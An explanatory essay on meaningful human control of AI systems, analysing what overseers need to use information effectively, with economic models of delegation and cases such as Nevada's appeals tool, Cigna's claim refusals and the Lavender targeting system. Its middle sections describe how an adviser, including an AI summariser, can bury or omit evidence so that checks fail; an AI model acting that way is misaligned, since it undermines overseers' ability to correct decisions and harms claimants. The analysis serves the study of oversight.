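# Formal and Effective Access to Information in Meaningful Human Control

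## Having information and being able to use it

Meaningful human control is the standard that a human must control a system in substance and not only in name. Campaigners first proposed it for weapons in 2013. Related ideas now appear in military policy and in general law on artificial intelligence, where the European Union's AI Act uses the term "human oversight". An overseer is the person whose job is to check, approve, override or stop an AI system. Whether she controls anything depends a good deal on what information reaches her and what she can do with it.

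Suppose an AI system recommends that a benefits officer refuse a claim. She has the full case file of about sixty pages, and three minutes to decide before the next case. If the claimant complains, the agency can truthfully reply that a human with complete access to the file made the decision.

Three minutes is a realistic figure. Nevada's employment agency is introducing a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefits, according to the Associated Press story *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The tool compares the transcript of a hearing with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then drafts a decision. A state employee, the appeals referee, checks the draft before ruling. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), an official estimated that drafting would take two minutes and the referee's check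 "another three to five". An agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that the check would take 10 to 30 minutes. Both estimates are officials' expectations, not measurements of how long referees take.

Formal access means that the evidence is available to the person whose task is to control the system, whether or not that person can use it. Effective access means that the person can read the relevant evidence in time, understand it, judge it and act on the judgment. The officer has formal access to the file. For effective access she needs availability, time, comprehension, expertise and power to act, and she can lack any one of these while having the other four.

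### The five conditions

Availability comes first because nothing else can make up for missing information. Suppose the officer has all afternoon, reads the file with ease, knows benefits law and may overrule the system. The claim is being refused because of an absence from work, and the claimant's doctor wrote a letter explaining that absence, but the mailroom never scanned it. The officer will wrongly refuse the claim, however careful the review. Even a complete case file leaves out evidence about the system itself, such as which documents it processed and how often it makes mistakes on similar claims. Nevada's agency had a similar problem. Its director acknowledged that during testing the tool cited incorrect statutes and failed to pull information from all the hearing documents, according to an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. He says the agency has since dealt with both faults.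 A referee reading a fluent draft can't notice a skipped exhibit unless she goes back to the exhibits or the screen lists what the tool used.

Now suppose the doctor's letter is in the file, on page 41. The officer would understand it at a glance and know what to do about it, but her three minutes end when she is on page 6, so lack of time is the only thing that stops her from using it.

Comprehension is the ability to tell what the evidence means. Even with an hour to review the claim, the officer may not understand the figure 0.82 next to the recommendation. It could be the estimated probability that the claim is invalid, the system's confidence in its recommendation, or the claim's similarity to earlier refusals. These readings call for different decisions, and long experience of benefits law will not help her determine which one is correct.

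Expertise is the ability to judge whether the evidence, once understood, is right. Suppose the system explains that the claimant left the job voluntarily, so the rules bar payment. A new recruit can understand this, but only someone who knows the rules well would notice that they make an exception for people who leave because of illness. A plainer explanation would not help the recruit here, although it would have solved the problem of the 0.82.

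The remaining requirement is the power to act. Suppose the officer finds the letter, understands it, knows that the exception applies and presses "override", but this sends the case to a queue where supervisors routinely restore the system's recommendation. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call an option like this, which only seems to let a person influence the system, a "pseudo-option". A broken stop button is a simpler example. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, though the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. For example, they suggest that people may not override a system if they would have to file a report on it and doubt that they could justify themselves.

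The conditions are separable, but they affect one another. Extra documents make more information available but leave less time to use it. The power to act may even affect knowledge. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. This is evidence of what participants felt, which may not match what they knew. Still, an officer who has learned that her overrides have no effect probably has less reason to look for the information on page 41.

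### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons control. The paper was a reply to the UK government. A minister had told Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" from existing practice. According to the note, this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 observed that a human would always set some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone was clearly not enough. The words "human control" therefore exclude very little on their own, so "meaningful" was needed to set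 a stricter requirement.

It set three initial requirements, information, action and accountability, and left the list open. Information means that the operator and the planners of an attack need adequate contextual information on the target area, why any specific object has become a suggested target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Action means that a human operator must start the attack by a positive act. Accountability means that those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

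Information has been part of the requirement from the start, and it includes the reasons behind the machine's suggestion as well as data. But the requirement covers only what information the operator has, not how long she has had it or whether she has taken it in. Article 36's memorandum *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (November 2013) gives the extreme case of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, use nearly the same example, but their operator lacks "cognitive clarity or awareness", which could also describe someone who has a full screen of information and doesn't understand it.

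Article 36 asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", but the phrase soon circulated without those last three words, as the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. The omission matters for access because the information people need depends on what they are trying to control. An officer needs the claimant's file to control one refusal, but somebody controlling the system that produces thousands of refusals needs error rates, which no single file contains.

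### Four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group drawn from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, approach the matter from its purpose. Oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, they argue, so it is effective when the overseer is in a position to reduce risk. On their definition that holds if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
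- Epistemic access: she has sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she decides.
- Self-control: she can decide for any course of action open to her and follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do what the role is for.

On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Calling an overseer effective means that she is effective enough for her setting, but they don't specify how much is enough.

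The five conditions of effective access cover only part of this ground, and they divide it more finely.

| Condition of effective access | Nearest condition in Sterz and colleagues | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Epistemic access | She cannot know what never reaches her |
| Time | Epistemic access, sometimes causal power | A few seconds may be too short to take in a warning, or even to press the button |
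| Comprehension | Epistemic access | Understandable systems and readable outputs add to what she knows |
| Expertise | Epistemic access, sometimes causal power | Specialists recognise wrong outputs better and may have more ways to respond |
| Power to act | Causal power | She needs an option that changes the result |
| No counterpart | Self-control | Exhaustion or boredom can defeat an overseer who has full access |
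| No counterpart | Fitting intentions | So can a conflict of interest |

Four of the five conditions thus fall mainly under epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues would resist the separate entry for expertise, or at least for competence in general. They reason that a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so the definition already contains competence. This seems logically right, but the finer division still helps to diagnose failures that need different remedies. An agency whose officers lack epistemic access has to work out whether to fix its scanning, schedule, screens or training.

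*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes epistemic access as knowledge of the system, its state, the potential interventions and their consequences. The officer therefore needs to know more than the case file supplies, including whether an override pays the claimant this week or only restarts the process.

A more recent framework is similar to the five conditions but divides the problem differently. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether overseers have the right information, detect the relevant cues, interpret them correctly and are able to act, and whether an intervention is feasible in the circumstances. Detection is a useful addition, since an officer can turn to page 41 and skim past the letter. Time is not a separate item, but it appears as late information, information displayed too briefly and the effort an intervention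 requires. The framework also includes authority, skill and willingness in the ability to act, so it covers some of the motives that effective access leaves out. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

### Recommending, and acting unless stopped

So far the officer's system only recommends. Suppose the agency changes one setting, so that the refusal letter goes out when the three minutes end unless she stops it. She has the same file, training and button as before. But if she is still unsure when the time runs out, the claimant now gets a refusal, whereas before the claim would have stayed open until she decided.

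Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the human a gate in the original arrangement, because no decision is made without her, and a switch in the altered one, because the process runs by itself and she can only redirect it. On a well-known scale of automation levels, the change from one to the other is just one step among many. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that her role changes in kind at that step.

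The information an overseer needs depends on whether the system waits for her approval or acts unless she stops it. When the system waits for approval, it brings each case to her, and she must judge whether the recommendation is right. The evidence on the individual claim may be enough for that. When the system acts unless stopped, she must first notice that a case deserves attention. For this she needs to see what the system is about to do, how that departs from its normal behaviour, how long she has to intervene and what will happen if she halts it. Baum and Laux add that this veto role demands sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part.

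An operator also has to know what the system will do if she doesn't respond. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines an armed drone that asks its operators to authorise a strike on a vehicle fifteen seconds away from a residential area. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die. An operator asked for authorisation could reasonably assume that the drone wouldn't fire without it. Article 36's demand for a positive act would forbid such a design. Trabucco objects that the demand also sacrifices the speed for which armed forces want autonomous weapons. That loss is real, but it is hardly a reason not to tell the operator whether her system will fire without an answer.

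The common phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish having information from being able to use it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, usually without expecting them to act, whereas a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that a system has a human in the loop when an officer receives a copy of every refusal but cannot stop any of them.

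Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee oversight either. Baum and Laux note that someone who clicks "approve" on every case acts as a gate but oversees nothing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. According to Sterz and colleagues, it becomes more likely as the machine becomes more reliable, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks, and a long run without trouble can turn this into carelessness. Skip Daly, a state senator who opposes Nevada's reliance on the appeals tool, described this change to The Nevada Independent: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

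Both arrangements assume that there is a decision to approve or veto. AI agents pursue a goal through many small steps, often without any such decision. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence every hour. If she reviews each message, she loses the benefit of delegating. If she reviews only overall patterns, she may notice harm only after it has happened. They propose that she set rules and escalation conditions in advance, inspect the logs afterwards and revise the rules. She then needs less evidence about each case but much more foresight about cases in general. If the benefits officer worked this way, she would have to foresee, before the doctor's letter arrived, that a medical explanation might turn up, and instruct the system to stop and ask her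 when one did.

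## Why a person with the right to decide may leave the decision to an adviser

A benefits officer may be free to overrule the system, face no penalty for doing so, and still approve nearly everything it recommends. Economists explain why this can be reasonable. Checking takes time and attention, and if the adviser is usually right, most checks gain her nothing. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, analysed this for human organisations. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors that they barely control, and the board often approves whatever the top executives bring to it.

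### Who learns what, and at what cost

The model has a principal, who has the final say, and an agent, who advises her. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first, neither can tell the projects apart. At least one is so bad that a person who knows nothing about them does better to choose none, which yields a payoff of zero.

The agent's effort gives him a probability e of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise he learns nothing more. The principal likewise chooses a probability E of learning everything. This reduces her payoff by g(E), and each further increase in E reduces it by more than the last. The agent then tells her as much of what he knows as he likes, and she decides.

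If the principal has learned the payoffs, she picks her favourite project, worth B to her, whatever the agent advises. If only the agent has learned them, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. Here α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his interests match hers. In the simplest version of the model, it is the probability that the same project is best for both. She may not be able to tell whether his proposal is also best for her, but rejecting it would give her zero and choosing another project would be a blind guess. She therefore approves it, which gives the agent real authority. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead.

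Her expected payoff is therefore:

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The first term is the probability that she is informed, multiplied by B. The second is the probability that she is uninformed and the agent is informed, (1 − E)e, multiplied by the αB that his favourite project brings her. The last is the cost of her own investigation. She raises E until a little more of it costs exactly as much as it gains:

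(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

Here g′(E) is the marginal cost of learning. The left side is B, which she gets when she is informed, minus αeB, which she can expect if she relies on the agent. This difference shrinks towards zero as α and e approach 1.

### A worked example

Suppose that B = 1, e = 0.9 and α = 0.9, and that g(E) = kE²/2, where a larger k makes learning more expensive. Then g′(E) = kE, and the principal chooses E = 0.19/k. (Aghion and Tirole assume that certainty is infinitely costly. This cost function drops that assumption, which makes no difference so far from certainty.)

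| Outcome | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The principal becomes informed and decides | 19% | 9.5% |
| The agent decides in practice | about 73% | about 81% |
| Neither is informed, and nothing happens | about 8% | about 9% |

With k = 1, the agent chooses something other than the principal's favourite in a tenth of the cases he decides, or about 7% of all cases. The principal knows this and is still right not to check more. The best possible amount of checking gives her about 0.83, only slightly more than the 0.81 she would get by never checking.

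With a poor adviser, for whom e and α are both 0.5, she would become informed in 75% of cases and he would decide in only 12.5%. So the better informed and better aligned an adviser seems, the less she checks him and the more he decides, although she keeps the right to overrule him.

A principal also leaves more decisions to her agents when she has to divide her attention among them. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a principal with several agents, where her burden of investigating depends on how much she investigates in total. With ten agents like the one in the example and k = 1, she becomes informed about each agent's projects only 1.9% of the time, and each agent decides in about 88% of cases. Urgency also makes her more likely to approve, because investigating delays the benefit.

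So far, the benefits officer has investigated at the same time as the agent. She usually starts after his recommendation arrives, which changes the condition to (1 − α)B = g′(E). The agent's probability of being informed drops out because, once she has a proposal, she no longer has to worry that he will find nothing. Her effort now depends on how far she trusts the proposal. In the example with k = 1, her checks succeed for only 10% of proposals, and she approves the other 90%.

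That trust has to cover more when the adviser is an AI system. Aghion and Tirole's agent admits when he has learned nothing, because a random project could hurt him too. A system that produces a recommendation on every claim gives no such warning. For the officer, α therefore has to be the chance that a recommendation is right, accounting for both wrong objectives and plain mistakes.

Aghion and Tirole also argue that principals have a reason not to intervene, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him puts in less effort. This reason seems much weaker for software, since a system processes a claim just as thoroughly whether or not the officer reads the file.

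A human may make less effort when an AI has the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this by replacing the principal's own investigation with an AI that finds her best project with probability E, and letting a human agent supply an answer when the AI fails. As the AI improves, the agent's work matters in fewer cases, so the agent is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". In the simplest numerical version, the agent's effort is 1 − E. With B = 1 and α = 0.9, an organisation gets 0.9 without the AI, but only 0.725 with an AI that succeeds half the time. The AI must succeed in about 89% of cases for the organisation to do as well as it did without one. The size of this loss depends heavily on an extreme assumption, that without an AI the human tries hard enough to succeed every time. Still, the loss of effort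 gives an organisation a reason to hold back a better AI.

### When the adviser chooses the evidence

In these models, the principal investigates for herself. When she learns the payoffs, she learns all of them, including those the agent would prefer not to disclose. An officer who checks a case only by reading the system's summary of the file is in a worse position, because this check won't reveal the doctor's letter if the summary leaves it out.

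An adviser who stands to lose from a check has a reason to make it harder. Aghion and Tirole model this by letting the agent choose whether to volunteer information that makes the principal's investigation easier. When the principal is informed, she gets her way, and the agent can expect a fraction β of his own best outcome. When she isn't, he gets his best outcome in full with probability e, the chance that he finds it. He therefore helps her only if β is greater than e. With e = 0.9 and β = 0.8, he keeps quiet. In the basic model, the same agent would always share the information if the final decision were his, since she could no longer use it to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would survive in richer models, and they find that subordination can encourage communication when interests are close enough.

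An AI system can have the same effect without such a motive. A summariser that ranks documents by how well they support the recommendation would put the doctor's letter at the bottom even if nobody wanted to hide it. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. The paper draws on Dewatripont and Tirole's work on advocacy, in which advocates produce selective information and competition between opposing advocates limits this, partly because the loser can appeal. In the benefits office, such competition would mean letting the claimant's side show the officer page 41 without passing it through the system whose recommendation she is checking.

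### Telling her everything and leaving her uninformed

Suppose instead that the adviser withholds nothing. *Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole 2004; published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2005) gives the example of a new theorem with a thirty-page proof. A reader who has only a minute, knows little mathematics, or is given an unreadable text has to judge the theorem by the author's reputation. Economists call information "hard" if the receiver can verify it and "soft" if she has to take the sender's word. The proof could be either, depending on how much effort the writer and reader put in.

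In their main model the probability that the receiver understands the message is:

p = xy

where x is the sender's effort to explain and y is the receiver's effort to take it in, each between 0 and 1. Because the efforts multiply, neither can fully make up for the other. If the sender explains almost perfectly (x = 0.95) but the receiver can manage only a tenth of the effort required (y = 0.1), she understands less than 10% of the time. Each also has less reason to try when the other isn't trying. Dewatripont and Tirole get similar results for total effort when they let one party's work substitute for the other's, so the multiplication itself isn't essential.

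Now suppose that the receiver must approve or reject a proposal. It is worth r_H to her if it is good and r_L if it is bad, where r_L is negative, and rejecting it pays zero. Here α is the probability that the proposal is good for her. Without understanding anything, she does best to approve if α is at least:

α* = −r_L / (r_H − r_L)

If a bad proposal would hurt the receiver as much as a good one would help her, this threshold is 50%. Below it, a sender who wants approval has to explain the proposal. Above it, a sender who doesn't know whether the proposal is good for her doesn't explain it, because she will approve anyway and an explanation could only change her mind. The receiver can therefore be worse off when her interests and the sender's become better aligned. Just below the threshold, she approves only proposals that she has understood to be good, whereas just above it she approves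 everything and gains little more than zero on average.

If the sender knows whether his proposal is good for the person deciding, she may be able to protect herself by treating a failure to explain as a bad sign and refusing to approve. For some values of α above the threshold, this expectation can sustain itself, because the sender of a good proposal then has to make the effort to explain it. But it is also possible that the sender explains nothing and she approves automatically.

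Dewatripont and Tirole distinguish the substance of a message from "cues", meaning information about the sender's credibility, such as a track record. A favourable cue makes both parties work harder on the substance as long as the receiver remains below the threshold. If the cue lifts her above it, both stop working on the substance. A true accuracy figure at the top of the officer's screen could have this effect by removing her reason to read the file.

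The most obvious way for an adviser to disclose everything and still leave the decision-maker uninformed is to send her too much to read. Dewatripont and Tirole mention managers who bury a board of directors in minor information, and patent attorneys who cite piles of mildly relevant patents to time-pressed examiners. Sending very little would look suspicious. In their example, the receiver has time to read only one document. Some proposals take one document to understand and others take two, and only the sender knows which. He sends one document when the proposal is good and one is enough. When the proposal is bad, he always sends two. When she receives two, she can't tell whether the proposal is good, but she may still do best to approve it, since some good proposals also need two documents.

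Suppose that 90% of proposals are good, that half of all proposals need two documents, and that approving a bad proposal does as much harm as approving a good one does good. Good proposals with two documents then make up 45% of all proposals, and bad ones make up 10%, so she approves proposals with two documents, and every bad proposal gets through. If she had time to read two documents, she would catch them all. The tactic fails if few good proposals have two documents. If only 5% of proposals needed two documents, a proposal with two would probably be bad, and she would reject it.

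The order of the pages can do similar damage. The officer who stops on page 6 learns only what someone put on the first six pages. Dewatripont and Tirole also model communication in two stages. If the receiver fails to understand the first stage, she doubts the sender's motivation, and then tries less hard or gives up. They don't treat this as a tactic, but if the opening pages are technical boilerplate, an officer may well stop before she reaches the easy page that matters.

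Difficulty corresponds to a low x. A log of internal scores might contain everything the system computed about a claim, but if nobody has translated the scores into reasons, she learns very little from it however hard she tries.

In the model, communication is more likely to succeed when the receiver must understand the message to act on it, or must be ready to defend the decision to others. Dewatripont and Tirole cite social psychology experiments in which people thought harder about a message when they expected to explain it to a friend or discuss it in an interview, and less hard when they shared the evaluation with a group. An officer who has to write the reasons for a refusal herself is closer to the people who expected to explain the message. An officer who receives a finished draft, as Nevada's referees will, can approve it without being able to explain it.

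### Partial knowledge and mistaken trust

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal knows either everything or nothing, and she knows which. An officer who has read six pages out of sixty is in neither state. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, treat checking as a matter of degree, with each extra bit of effort catching fewer additional errors. The benefit of a check is proportional to how often the AI is wrong, so if its accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the same check is worth a tenth as much. The central lesson therefore doesn't depend on all-or-nothing knowledge. They also find that a small difference in skill can change behaviour abruptly. A worker slightly better at spotting errors than her colleague may hand the whole task to the AI and check the result, while the colleague still does it by hand.

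With partial knowledge, the officer may overrule a correct recommendation because of something she half understood, a danger that the 1997 model excludes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people reduced their effort when they saw confident AI predictions, much as the models imply. But people also gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. This counts against a simple picture in which an uninformed person approves, since some people who know little don't realise it.

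The model also assumes that the principal knows how far she can trust the agent. In the first example, she might believe α is 0.9 when it is really 0.6. She would still become informed in only 19% of cases and the agent would still decide in about 73%, but his choice would be the wrong one for her in about 29% of all cases. Had she known the true value, she would have investigated enough to become informed in 46%.

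Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model this kind of mistake. When workers judge the AI's capability correctly, a larger AI improves joint performance. When they overestimate it, they cut their effort so much that over some range a more capable AI makes joint performance worse. Underestimating it only slows the improvement. Experience may not correct the mistake, because somebody who rarely checks the adviser's work learns little about how good it is. Qi and Wang cite an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are.

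### When approval is the wrong choice

In the 1997 model, an uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because even a proposal that suits only the agent does her no harm on average. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that this follows from the payoffs they chose. If one of the possible projects would cost her money, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that the proposal is not that project. Her right to decide is then useful even though she is uninformed, provided the decision can wait.

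*Modes of Communication* gives a threshold that quantifies this point. If a wrong approval does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, she should approve unread recommendations only when at least 90% of them are right. If it does ninety-nine times as much harm, she needs 99%. An adviser who is right 95% of the time meets the first threshold but not the second. Wrongly cutting off somebody's only income may well be as harmful as the second case, in which case leaving the claim open is better than approving a refusal she hasn't understood.

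*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that when an adviser becomes better informed, the payoff from delegating to the adviser can fall for the person with the right to decide. The adviser's added information can hurt her if she delegates out of habit, but not if she chooses optimally between delegating and acting herself.

These models are also hard to apply to an overseer because they assign B to the principal, whereas the officer is an employee. A wrongly refused claimant bears most of the harm from the officer's mistake. In the model of *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person may accept an AI's advice even when she is more likely to be right than it is, because the expected reward for working out her own answer is too small to justify the effort. Approving the advice is then the best choice for her, even though it is bad for everyone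 else concerned.

If an organisation pays her for accurate decisions, it has to pay more to keep her looking for the AI's errors as they become rarer. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) finds that the payment has to rise in inverse proportion to the error rate, so cutting errors from one in ten to one in a thousand would multiply the payment by a hundred. The paper proposes mixing in "sentinel tasks", so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI is wrong.

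## Time and attention: how much of the evidence a person can read

In the economic models, an adviser's principal decides for herself how much checking is worthwhile. In an office, checking mostly takes time, and a manager usually decides how much time each officer gets. Anyone who knows the number of cases, the number of staff and the length of a file can work out beforehand how much of the evidence officers will read.

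### What ten officers can read

Suppose the benefits office has ten officers who each work six productive hours a day, or 3,600 minutes in total. If 1,200 cases arrive every day, the officers have an average of three minutes per case. Reading a sixty-page file in full takes 25 minutes, so they could read 144 files, or 12%, if they ignored all the others. But every case needs a decision. If opening a case, glancing at the recommendation and recording a decision takes one minute, the officers can read only 100 files in full and must decide the other 1,100 cases in a minute each (100 × 25 + 1,100 × 1 = 3,600).

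| | 1,200 cases a day | 2,400 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 3 minutes | 90 seconds |
| Files read in full if the rest get no time | 144 (12%) | 144 (6%) |
| Files read in full if the rest get one minute each | 100 (8%) | 50 (2%) |
| Officers needed to read every file | 84 | 167 |

When the number of files doubles, the share that officers read in full falls to a quarter of what it was, because quick glances now take about two-thirds of the day.

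An office can catch more errors by reading only the doubtful cases and letting the rest through. Suppose that 60 of the 1,200 recommendations are wrong, and that an officer who reads a whole file always notices the mistake. Reading 144 files at random would catch about seven errors a day. If some method flags 144 files that include 40 of the errors, reading those files would catch all 40 with the same effort. An office with 3,600 minutes should therefore use such a method.

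Whether officers find the other 20 errors depends on who or what chooses the files to flag. If the system flags cases in which its confidence is low, it will pick out files with conflicting evidence. But when the mailroom has failed to scan a doctor's letter, nothing in the remaining documents lowers the system's confidence, so the refusal goes out without an officer reading the file. The same happens if the system consistently misreads a rule. Random reading would have found two or three of these 20 errors a day, whereas reading only flagged files finds none of them. The office also loses its chance to learn that these errors exist, because its officers find errors only in flagged files, which makes the flags appear to work.

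The office could keep 24 of its 144 full readings for unflagged files chosen at random. If the 120 most doubtful files still contain the 40 errors, the random readings would find about nine of the hidden errors a month. That is a small number, but it's enough to show that the system is missing errors in the files it doesn't flag.

Flagging doesn't remove the effect of volume either. If 12% of cases deserve a flag and the volume doubles, the officers have 288 flagged files and can still read only 144. The office must then leave flagged files unread or raise the threshold for a flag. If it raises the threshold, the number of staff determines which claims count as doubtful.

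### A second for a claim

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused with the help of an algorithm, according to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained for a 2023 investigation. The algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the refusal. Former employees said that the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. The doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022.

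The people signing were physicians, and one of them had been a medical director at Cigna for over thirty years, so lack of expertise doesn't explain this. More expertise wouldn't have helped them in 1.2 seconds. The case therefore separates time from expertise more clearly than most. It separates time from availability less clearly, because two former Cigna doctors said that the claims in the queue lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

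A longer review didn't always correct the result. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, and he appealed. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. Few refusals would reach an outside doctor, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

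Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that refusing a claim after treatment did not deny anyone care. It also said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details and did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna health plan members later sued the company in California over the practice.

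### Twenty seconds for a target

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes a similar kind of approval in the war in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The officers said they were not required to examine the raw intelligence behind a target or to ask why Lavender had marked it.

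One of them, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. He used that time to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a female target was probably a mistake. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* later attributed the 20-second figure to "intelligence officers" in the plural, which is more general than the evidence supports.

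Twenty seconds may well be enough to tell a man's voice from a woman's. By B.'s account, the army had narrowed the check to a question that could be answered in that time. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that it was right about 90% of them. After that, nobody had to check whether a particular man belonged to Hamas. A male civilian carrying a militant's old phone would pass B.'s check, even if B. spent ten minutes on it.

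Another officer defended the practice as a sensible use of scarce time. He thought verifying a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's effort, but verifying a junior militant was not. A principal who checks only the decisions that matter most to her reasons the same way, but here somebody else was harmed when an error was missed.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It gave no figure for the time analysts take. Even if the directives required independent examination, officers like B. could have ignored them. Outsiders cannot settle the matter. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from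 the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that they would need full access to the army's systems to test what the magazine reported.

### When the deadline is real

Cigna's doctors refused claims within a second, though no outside event forced them to decide that fast. But crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, may have only moments to decide, because they have to stop missiles in flight. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

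*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by Noel Sharkey, gives the shootings (which it dates to 2004) as an example of what happens when people must veto an attack quickly. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. He argues that people under time pressure fall back on fast, automatic reasoning. They settle on one reading of an ambiguous situation, accept what the computer suggests and don't consider what evidence might be missing. His conditions for human control therefore include enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely effects of an attack.

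The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado gives a slightly different account, in which the crew had to approve the shot rather than decide whether to veto it. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to the inquiry, they had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

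The crew would have received new evidence if they had waited a few more seconds, whereas the benefits officer has the same sixty pages no matter how long the reading takes. But waiting would have been dangerous, because a real missile could have destroyed their radar and killed them. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That can help only to the extent that the crew has time to use it, so the useful changes have to come earlier, in training and in how the system classifies aircraft.

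### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select targets. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that after three weeks the American campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day (cited in Newsmax's *AI at War*, 2026).

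A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because planners can prepare targets long before a war and many people can work on them at once. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, compared working time more directly. He said that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about a thousand targets for the second Gulf War, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks.

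If the earlier planners worked forty-hour weeks, they had roughly 50 to 100 hours per target. The one person in Sankar's comparison would have had about five minutes per target, even working twelve hours a day without a day off. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his comparison leaves out anyone who checked the targets afterwards. Even so, the planner could probably have read very little of the underlying intelligence.

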